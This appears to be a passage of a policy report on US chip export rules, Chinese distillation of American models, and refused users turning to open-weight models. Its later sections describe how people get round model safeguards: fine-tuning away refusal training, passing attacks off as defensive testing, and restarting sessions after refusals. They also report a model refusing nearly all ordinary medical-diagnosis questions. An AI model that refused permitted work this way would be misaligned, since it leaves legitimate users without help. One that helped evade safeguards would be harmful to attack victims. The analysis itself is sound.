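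The threat of further restrictions is weakest for Chinese subsidiaries that bought their own chips abroad before BIS tightened the rules in May 2026. The November rule seems to cover a subsidiary that gives its Chinese parent access to a large cluster. But such a subsidiary already needs a license for any new chips, so it has less to lose than a Malaysian operator does.

The legality of earlier rentals is also disputed. Wiley's summary treats them as lawful, but Morrison Foerster writes that BIS now makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. Operators with Chinese tenants may hesitate to apply for a license because an application describes what they have been doing.

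**Servers in the United States.** The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because selling a chip there is not an export. Oddly, this means a Chinese developer now needs a licensed supplier to rent 2,000 chips in Norway but not to rent the same number in Virginia.

Few Chinese companies may want to use this gap. The shortage of sites and the risk of US surveillance may have steered earlier rentals elsewhere, and both remain. Congress may also close the gap soon. The gap may be somewhat useful to Washington, since American authorities can seize equipment or serve a court order much more easily in Virginia than in Jakarta.

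### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require a license for renting out remote access to a chip, even if the chip isn't shipped or put to a new use.

If Congress expressly gave BIS power over remote access, BIS could regulate Chinese companies' use of data centers inside the United States. BIS could also deal directly with chips installed before November 2026, because the license would apply to the continuing service rather than to the next delivery. The present rule would also be easier to defend legally. A data center that objects to needing a license when it changes customers can now cite BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014, but that objection would be much weaker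 if BIS had express authority from Congress.

The act would not stop any rental by itself. BIS would still have to write rules on which customers, chips and amounts of computing power need a license, and it could leave the threshold unchanged. The act also would not make it easier to find out who owns a shell company in Singapore.

The House passed the bill in January 2026, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming legislation on December 4. If the Senate has not passed it by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it and the House will have to vote on it again. The large majority in the House suggests this would delay the bill more than endanger it, but the Senate has had it for almost a year.

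### The first responses

Companies began responding before the rule took effect, rushing to reserve chips abroad, AsiaOne reported. A reservation alone was of limited use, because the supplier of any chips delivered later would still need a license. Companies whose chips were running before November 19 were better off, because the operators of those chips have 90 days to apply for a license. The rush also increased renting just before the rule took effect, which will complicate comparisons of renting before and after the rule.

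On November 17, the day after the Commerce Department released the text, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, but also asked for talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The ministry argued that the rule broke agreements between the two countries' leaders and endangered the world's chip supply. It named no specific countermeasure. The statement is good evidence that China objects, but it may have been partly a bargaining move, since Xi Jinping was due to host Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen days later and a trade truce between the countries is due to end in January.

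Suppliers seem to have reacted faster than the rule required. The rule allowed some shipments already in transit on November 19 to finish by December 21, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean business newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order.

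Banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These reports are secondhand and give no names or amounts, but the headline of a November 25 Bloomberg report, given in SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026), describes the same kind of disruption.

The most precise figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If all of it were three-year leases at Datasection's Sydney rate of about $29,700 per chip per year, it would cover about 141,000 chips, more than twice as many as in the largest known Chinese rentals with a published chip count.

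But the figure doesn't measure how much Chinese renting the rule has stopped. It combines canceled deals with delayed ones, which may go ahead once the supplier has a license. Some of the customers may not be Chinese, because every operator in the five countries that lacks an American parent company now needs a license. If the rule holds up a Malaysian company's order for Malaysian customers, it reduces the supply of computing power without affecting any Chinese developer.

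SemiAnalysis also predicts that Chinese developers will train their models in China and serve users from abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports. This would partly reverse the pattern of 2025, when the largest companies went abroad to train. The prediction makes sense given the threshold, because a training run needs many chips in one place, while a company can serve foreign users from small leases near those users. The prediction assumes that developers can find enough good chips in China, whether Chinese-made, licensed or smuggled.

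### What is too early to judge

By December 5 the rule had been in force for 16 days. The data centers most affected had more than two months left to apply for licenses, and no public record showed how BIS was deciding applications. The halted deliveries are poor evidence of the rule's lasting effect, because suppliers may have paused to review the rule and could resume shipping in January.

It is also too early to estimate the leakage rate. Analysts would need to know how far large rentals fell because of the rule and how much of the lost activity reappeared elsewhere. If the activity moves to small leases, cloud companies outside Southeast Asia should see more Chinese customers renting just below 12 million TPP. If developers turn to smuggled chips, the mark-up on those chips in China should rise, unless smugglers can increase supply as quickly as demand grows. If developers move to the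 United States, Chinese companies should appear as tenants or owners of new American data centers.

The February 17 deadline will be the clearest early test of the rule. Operators will have to get a license, end large leases to Chinese customers or risk losing access to American chips. If most of the large leases continue under licenses, the rule will have made foreign renting more visible to Washington without reducing it much. If the leases end, the developers who relied on them will have to decide whether the next best alternative is worth pursuing.

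## Does a shortage of computing power push developers to learn from rivals' models?

A developer with too few chips can save computing power through distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers have reportedly done this on a large scale, and a shortage of chips gives them an extra reason to. But distillation also saves money and time, and it is common where chips are plentiful, so much of it would probably happen without export controls.

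If a shortage does cause it, the activity has moved from chip sales or compute access to model access.

### What a rival's answers save

The developer starts with a model that can already handle language (the student). It gives many questions and tasks to a stronger model (the teacher), discards the bad answers and trains the student to imitate the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small project of this kind from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

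Learning from a rival's answers saves computing power because finding good solutions to hard problems can take many attempts. Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Suppose a developer wants correct solutions to 1 million problems, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text). If its own model succeeds once in 100 attempts, it has to generate about 1 trillion tokens. If the rival's model succeeds once in two attempts, it needs only 20 billion tokens, which are generated on the rival's chips. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost the developer $300,000.

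That price is a tiny fraction of what the teacher model's developer spent making it good at such problems. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that learning from a rival's model appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The team keeps the answer and can train on it as often as it likes.

### What still takes chips

A model needs pretraining before it can learn much from a rival's model. In this long first stage, it learns language, facts and code from a very large amount of text. Moonshot reported pretraining Kimi K2, an earlier model than K3, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Anthropic has attributed more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, they would total about 115 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of K2's pretraining data. For a given model, the computing power needed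 for training rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so training on these exchanges takes relatively little computing power but leaves the amount needed for pretraining almost unchanged.

A developer can avoid pretraining by starting from someone else's open-weight model, as the Shanghai researchers did, but the size and quality of that model then limit the new one. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies whose models they learn from.

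Serving users also takes chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, more than the memory of a server with eight Nvidia B300s (about 2.3 terabytes). Distillation can reduce the number of chips needed if it makes a small model good enough to replace a large one for some tasks.

Distillation can make up for a moderate shortage but not a severe one. Suppose a new model needs 80 units of computing power for pretraining and 40 for later stages, and distillation cuts the 40 to 10. A developer whose supply falls from 120 units to 90 can still finish the model by distilling. If its supply falls to 60, distillation won't be enough, and it has to wait or build a smaller model.

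### What American companies and agencies allege

In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American technology and national security think tank SCSP, brings together much more detailed claims that Anthropic published in February and June 2026. Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to the developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It counted about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in all.

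Anthropic reported higher numbers in September. It accused seven labs in China of using fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to distill Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The earlier Alibaba figure covers April 22 to June 5, so the two periods overlap and the figures can't be added.

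Anthropic made these counts itself, and SCSP labels the earlier ones as allegations that nobody has independently verified. An exchange can be anything from a one-line reply to a long computer program, and some exchanges had nothing to do with training. For example, US agencies say that MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write its own software.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Billions of tokens would be a tiny share of a large model's pretraining data, so that claim makes more sense for the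 later stages of training, when a few good examples can matter a lot.

Parts of the advisory are imprecise. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but both came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without getting around any access restriction.

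The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that data may have cost little to buy. If the 150,000 exchanges contained 5,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $11,000 at $15 per million tokens. The published figure also leaves out a larger cost, the money American companies spent training the models that produced the data.

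### Main reason or one factor?

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless on September 9, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the practice as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

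The two governments had already discussed the issue at meetings in Chengdu in July. Commerce Department officials warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports. Distillation itself is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

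A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing only partly supports the US official's view. On an Epoch AI index of more than 50 benchmarks, which SCSP uses, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the large campaigns from "at least late 2024", when most of that narrowing had already happened. Developers may have distilled American models earlier, undetected, but in the ten months after January 2025, with the alleged campaigns under way, the gap grew to about 9 points. It was back down to 5 when Kimi K3 scored 158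 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163. The alleged volume of distillation was much higher by then, so the US account fits 2026 better than the earlier period. However, SCSP notes that benchmark scores can't show how much of a developer's improvement came from distillation and how much from its own work.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building the model with both distilled data and restricted chips.

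Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used others in Thailand, probably for training, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 is an Nvidia Blackwell product. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 through an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection.

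At the time, a Chinese company needed a US license to buy such servers but not to rent them. Stanciuc reports that the White House had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department.

| Claim about Moonshot | Who makes it | How well supported it is |
|---|---|---|
| Its open-weight model K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters | Public release | Established |
| It relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop K3 | The Information | Reported |
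| It used GB300s in Thailand | Kratsios | Alleged |
| It acquired servers with GB300s | Kratsios | Alleged |
| It made more than 23 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic | Alleged, from Anthropic's own records |
| It trained K3 on answers from Fable 5 | Kratsios; NSA, CISA and FBI | Alleged |

The evidence that Moonshot used chips abroad is stronger than the evidence that it used Fable 5. The Information found that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), and people familiar with Moonshot have told Reuters that it rents computing power abroad for training. Neither report establishes whether Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand or owned any.

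Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time. Pretraining such a large model takes months, but Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers near the end, so a short interval doesn't rule out their use. The agencies repeated the claim in September. That month, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This confirms that Anthropic detected an attempt on its strongest models, but not that the answers ended up in K3.

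OpenAI made a separate accusation on September 30. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract protected reasoning, the record of how a model works through a task, from OpenAI's models. A student model can learn more from these steps than from the final answer alone. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, so this campaign probably contributed little to K3.

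### Do chips and distillation replace each other?

If the allegations about K3 are correct, Moonshot combined the two routes, using rented chips to train a very large model and Claude's answers to improve it. More chips can make distillation more useful, because a larger student model can learn more from the same answers.

In November 2026, new obstacles to both distillation and the use of computing power abroad made it clearer how far one can replace the other. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the interval between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. In that case, Kimi K4 would not arrive until around mid-2027. Moonshot evidently doesn't expect distillation to make up for the lost chips.

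More computing power doesn't fully make up for losing access to rivals' models. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which uses Chinese chips, but it missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. These accounts come from anonymous insiders, and companies have some interest in blaming delays on Washington.

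Moonshot has responded to each obstacle mostly by looking for another supplier of the same thing. It is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also begun to distill models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to copy, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

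### How model providers responded

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and stopped serving companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it doesn't serve. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, much like the headquarters test for chips. Anthropic cited distillation as one reason for the change. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

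An ownership ban works well against a subsidiary that signs up under its own name, but does little against someone who opens accounts under false names or buys access through a reseller. The US agencies describe a gray market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from.

All the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in 2026 took place after the ban. They averaged about 640,000 a day from April 22 to June 5 and about 1.6 million a day from May to July. Anthropic may have become better at spotting them, so the true increase could be smaller. If the attributions are right, though, the ban did not end the activity.

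Limits on individual accounts may work better. Anthropic counted a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. With a cap of 100 a day, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts to maintain that volume. The cap would also inconvenience legitimate customers whose software sends thousands of requests.

The agencies advise providers to look for accounts that use their full allowance from the first day, and to share what they find with each other and with cloud companies. Otherwise, a developer blocked by one provider can continue with another. The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could harm honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects, and the agencies say Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

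The reported delays at Moonshot and Z.ai are the best evidence that these safeguards have some effect. But distillers can adapt quickly. According to SCSP, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

### Would developers with enough chips distill anyway?

Many developers already train models on the outputs of other models. Google has far more computing power than most AI developers and designs its own AI chips, but its 2024 technical report on the Gemma 2 models describes training the smaller ones on the outputs of a larger model. Google did this because it produced better small models.

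Google used its own model as the teacher for Gemma 2. A company that trails its competitors has another reason to learn from their models, since copying a skill is usually cheaper than developing it, even if the company has plenty of chips. Leading companies have less to gain because they have few stronger models to learn from. Chinese developers might therefore distill more than American ones simply because they are behind.

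Differences between Chinese developers don't clearly point to a shortage as the cause either. Alibaba has a large cloud business and rents chips abroad, yet Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to it as to Moonshot. Alibaba is much larger and has more products to improve, and it may still have fewer chips than it wants. But if a chip shortage were the main cause, smaller developers would probably account for more of the exchanges.

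The timing is ambiguous too. The agencies trace Moonshot's campaign to "at least mid-2025", shortly after the United States restricted the H20. DeepSeek's allegedly began in late 2024, before that restriction, and MiniMax's and StepFun's in late 2025. New American models also came out throughout this period, and each gave developers a better model to learn from.

The November 2026 rule on remote access could provide a clearer test, because some developers may lose their rented chips after the February deadline while others, such as Z.ai, have their own data centers. If a shortage drives distillation, attempts should rise faster among the developers who lose chips. Model providers would have to count blocked attempts as well as successful exchanges, because their safeguards could reduce successful exchanges even if developers were trying more often.

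## Do users refused by a model provider run models themselves?

Some refused users run models themselves, but most have easier options. Another company's closed model may answer the request, and many companies sell access to open-weight models that they run on their own servers. Some attackers use open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, while others buy resold access to closed models.

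The closest thing to an experiment came in June 2026, when a US license requirement led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers for 19 days. Use of a new Chinese open-weight model rose sharply during that time, but the daily figures suggest that the model's release contributed more to the rise than the withdrawal did.

### What a provider can do while the model runs

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can check every request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems called classifiers check Claude Fable 5's requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack and can stop the model from responding. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic can also pass a blocked request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

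Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its staff can use this data to study how people got past the safeguards, and can shut down any attack they find in progress.

The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Some developers attach licenses that restrict how people use their models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but they would have to discover a violation and then enforce the license. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but Gomes cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a user can remove such safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

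Customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if the developer lets them fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. OpenAI could close the account of a customer who did this, but no one can recall a model that has already been downloaded.

### Whose hardware?

Someone who runs a model on their own computer needs no supplier's permission, and no company sees what they ask. If they rent a server, they must follow the cloud company's terms, which usually forbid crimes such as hacking. The company can end the service if the customer breaks these terms, but it seldom sees the requests or the answers because the customer controls the software.

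Many users of open-weight models don't run the models themselves. They send requests to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) counts at least 16 inference providers outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. An inference provider can log requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can, but it sets its own rules, which may be looser.

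| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's service | The developer | The developer |
| Open model at an inference provider | The inference provider | The inference provider |
| Open model on a rented server | Usually only the user | The cloud company |
| Open model on the user's own hardware | Only the user | No supplier |

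### How much hardware a large model needs

A parameter stored at 8 bits takes up one byte, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

The model barely fits. The remaining 128 gigabytes must hold the text it is working on, which limits how many long conversations it can handle at once.

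Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 20 H200s, spread over three servers, if each parameter were stored in 8 bits. Using 4 bits instead would cut this to two servers, usually with some loss of quality. A small model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits and can run on a good gaming computer.

A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $27 an hour, or $650 a day, at the rate for Datasection's Sydney site. A server with H200s, which are older, should cost less, although a customer who rents for a few days usually pays a higher rate than one who signs a three-year contract.

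Hosted access is much cheaper for most people than running a model themselves. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model in June 2026. At that price, $650 buys about 187 million tokens. Users who don't need that many every day would find it hard to justify their own server on cost alone.

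Controls on computing power do little to limit self-hosting on this scale. A server with eight H200s has a TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1 percent of the threshold in the US rule on remote access, so even a Chinese company could rent 94 such servers without crossing it.

### What a mover gives up

For ordinary work, the best open models were a few months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. Gordon reports that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in February and March, and that DeepSeek estimated it was three to six months behind the frontier. In July, Kimi K3 scored nearly as high as Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index.

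The gap in hacking ability was much larger. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes a July assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. One test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used browser component, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, up from 24 percent for the previous best open model. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest closed models achieved on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

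Another test measured how far the models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. With safeguards on, those models would refuse many of these tasks for an ordinary customer, and an attacker would have to trick them into helping. A refused attacker who switches to a weaker model that doesn't refuse therefore gives up less than the scores imply.

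These comparisons are several months old. American companies have released stronger models since July, while Moonshot's and Z.ai's next large models are late, so the gap has probably widened.

### Attackers use open models and resold accounts

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a wave of AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use security-testing software that lets a model carry out a series of steps by itself. They combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

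An attacker who switches to an open model has moved from model access to model weights, and the original developer can no longer block their requests. An attacker who buys resold access still sends requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can block those requests or close the account, even if it doesn't know who is behind them. The published accounts of the NCSC's findings don't give the share of attackers who take each route.

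Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that even easily accessible models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many attackers. Loui said that the safeguards on these older models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave basic instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

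Refusals are one reason to choose an open model, but low cost is another, and these attackers may never have tried a closed one. They may also have little need for the strongest models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

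Some more capable attackers have stayed with closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the group passed the work off to the model as defensive testing, then left an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to it. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The group could presumably have run an open model, but it used Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic detected the campaign. It may have thought that a stronger model was worth the risk of detection.

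### Why lawful users choose open models

Providers also refuse many lawful users. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested four closed models on RareBench, a benchmark for diagnosing rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none, and their first suggested diagnosis was correct in 21 to 28 percent of cases.

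A doctor refused by Fable 5 can therefore ask another closed model, even one from the same company. Anthropic's documentation said that Opus 4.8 would take over blocked requests automatically. That didn't happen for any of the 1,945 refusals in the study, which used the API, so some users may have to switch models themselves.

People run their own models for several reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models locally, and found that members wanted control, privacy and "unrestricted utility". Only the last is mainly about refusals. One member used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information private. Others complained that closed services were unreliable.

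Cost matters to them as well. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, not counting the hardware, and would have cost $400 through the cheapest API. Another thought an Apple computer would take six years to pay for itself. Members also found open models less capable than closed ones. The forum attracts people who already like running models, so it isn't evidence of what share of refused users end up running their own.

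Companies also have reasons other than refusals to use open models. An investor told Fortune (2026) that many companies train open models on specialized data to adapt them to a particular industry, partly because the models are free. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that the balance between open and closed models in one marketplace changed with their relative prices and abilities.

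The trade publication Forkast reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled 46.4 percent of the traffic in one set of usage data, compared with 35.7 percent for American models. It attributes the lead to both lower prices and US limits on access to the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which only about 20 vetted organizations could use at the time. The percentages don't show how much each cause contributed, and the price difference is large enough to explain much of the lead. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, about 14 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

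### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use either model. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

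The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On June 26 it let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter classifier.

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first US export control applied to an AI model rather than to chips. BIS had written such a control into the AI Diffusion Rule but never enforced it. Woodward and Rogoyski say the order stretched the long-standing view that foreigners who use American software remotely are not receiving an export.

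The cutoff was sudden and unrelated to what users wanted, which makes it useful for studying displacement. But Americans lost Fable 5 too, so they can't serve as a comparison group for foreign users. Few customers had come to depend on the model in three days. Z.ai also released a strong open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in the week after the order, which makes the effect of the cutoff harder to isolate.

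The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculated each developer's share of the traffic:

| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
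| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

*The post's daily figures imply that Z.ai's share was between 1 and 2 percent in the first two weeks, not zero.*

The post concludes that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost, but its daily figures suggest that Z.ai's traffic grew mainly because it released a new model, GLM-5.2. On Monday, June 15, the first working day without Fable 5, Z.ai's models handled about 50 billion tokens, slightly less than on an average day before the order. Their traffic rose to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when it published the weights. If the loss of Fable 5 had been the main cause, some of the increase should have come on Monday.

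Z.ai also seems to have taken most of its added share from other Chinese developers. The five Chinese companies in the table together had 67.6 percent of traffic in the week of Fable 5's release and 65.8 percent in the last full week of the suspension. New models can draw users quickly without any ban. The post cites a RAND estimate that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of DeepSeek's release of R1.

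Anthropic kept most of its traffic. If its share had stayed at 20.7 percent through the last week of June, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens. It handled 5.6 trillion, or 15 percent less. That gap may overstate the loss, because the release of Fable 5 had temporarily raised Anthropic's share.

OpenRouter's figures aren't broken down by nationality, so they can't show whether foreigners left in greater numbers than Americans. They also miss self-hosting, because someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on a private server sends no traffic through OpenRouter. The increase in GLM-5.2 traffic on OpenRouter shows people using an open-weight model on somebody else's servers.

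Programmers who stayed with Anthropic may not have lost much. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who lost and regained access to Fable 5 with others who used Opus 4.8 throughout. It measured how often software projects accepted their code and found that, overall, the higher-scoring models did not help users get more work done. If Opus 4.8 was nearly as useful in practice, these users had little reason to look for another model. But the study covers only Claude Code, so it leaves out users who left for another company's tool.

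The suspension may have a larger effect over several years. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon quotes, expected companies and governments to explore non-American models, including open Chinese ones. CEPA, a think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Japan, however, suggested it might turn to OpenAI, which would keep it dependent on an American company's closed models.

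Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Open weights cost much less but protect only partly against losing access. A foreign government can keep the Chinese models it has downloaded, but Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing new ones.

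### Does refusing users make misuse harder to see?

Gomes warns that restrictions push people into unsupervised channels. The usual reply is that most users stay, and that those who leave end up with a weaker model. For lawful users, the evidence mostly supports this reply. Someone refused by Fable 5 can often use another closed model, and Anthropic kept most of its OpenRouter traffic when it had to withdraw its best model.

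Gomes's argument is stronger for attackers. In the simulated company network, the strongest closed models succeeded in about 65 percent of attempts and Kimi K3 in 10 percent. But someone running an open model can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

So ten attempts with the open model are about as likely to succeed as one with the closed model. Repeated attempts are easier for the victim to notice, and the NCSC says current AI-assisted attacks are noisy. Trying again doesn't help with tasks the open model can't do at all, such as running code of the attacker's choice in the V8 test. Refusals by closed providers should therefore protect more against difficult attacks than against attacks on systems with well-known weaknesses.

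If 40 percent of refused attackers switched to open models and the rest gave up, refusals would increase total harm only if those who switched did, on average, more than 2.5 times as much damage as before. That seems unlikely with a weaker model, unless attackers can continue for much longer without a provider to stop them. This is a real possibility, since Anthropic could detect the state-sponsored campaign against 30 organizations only because the group was using its servers.

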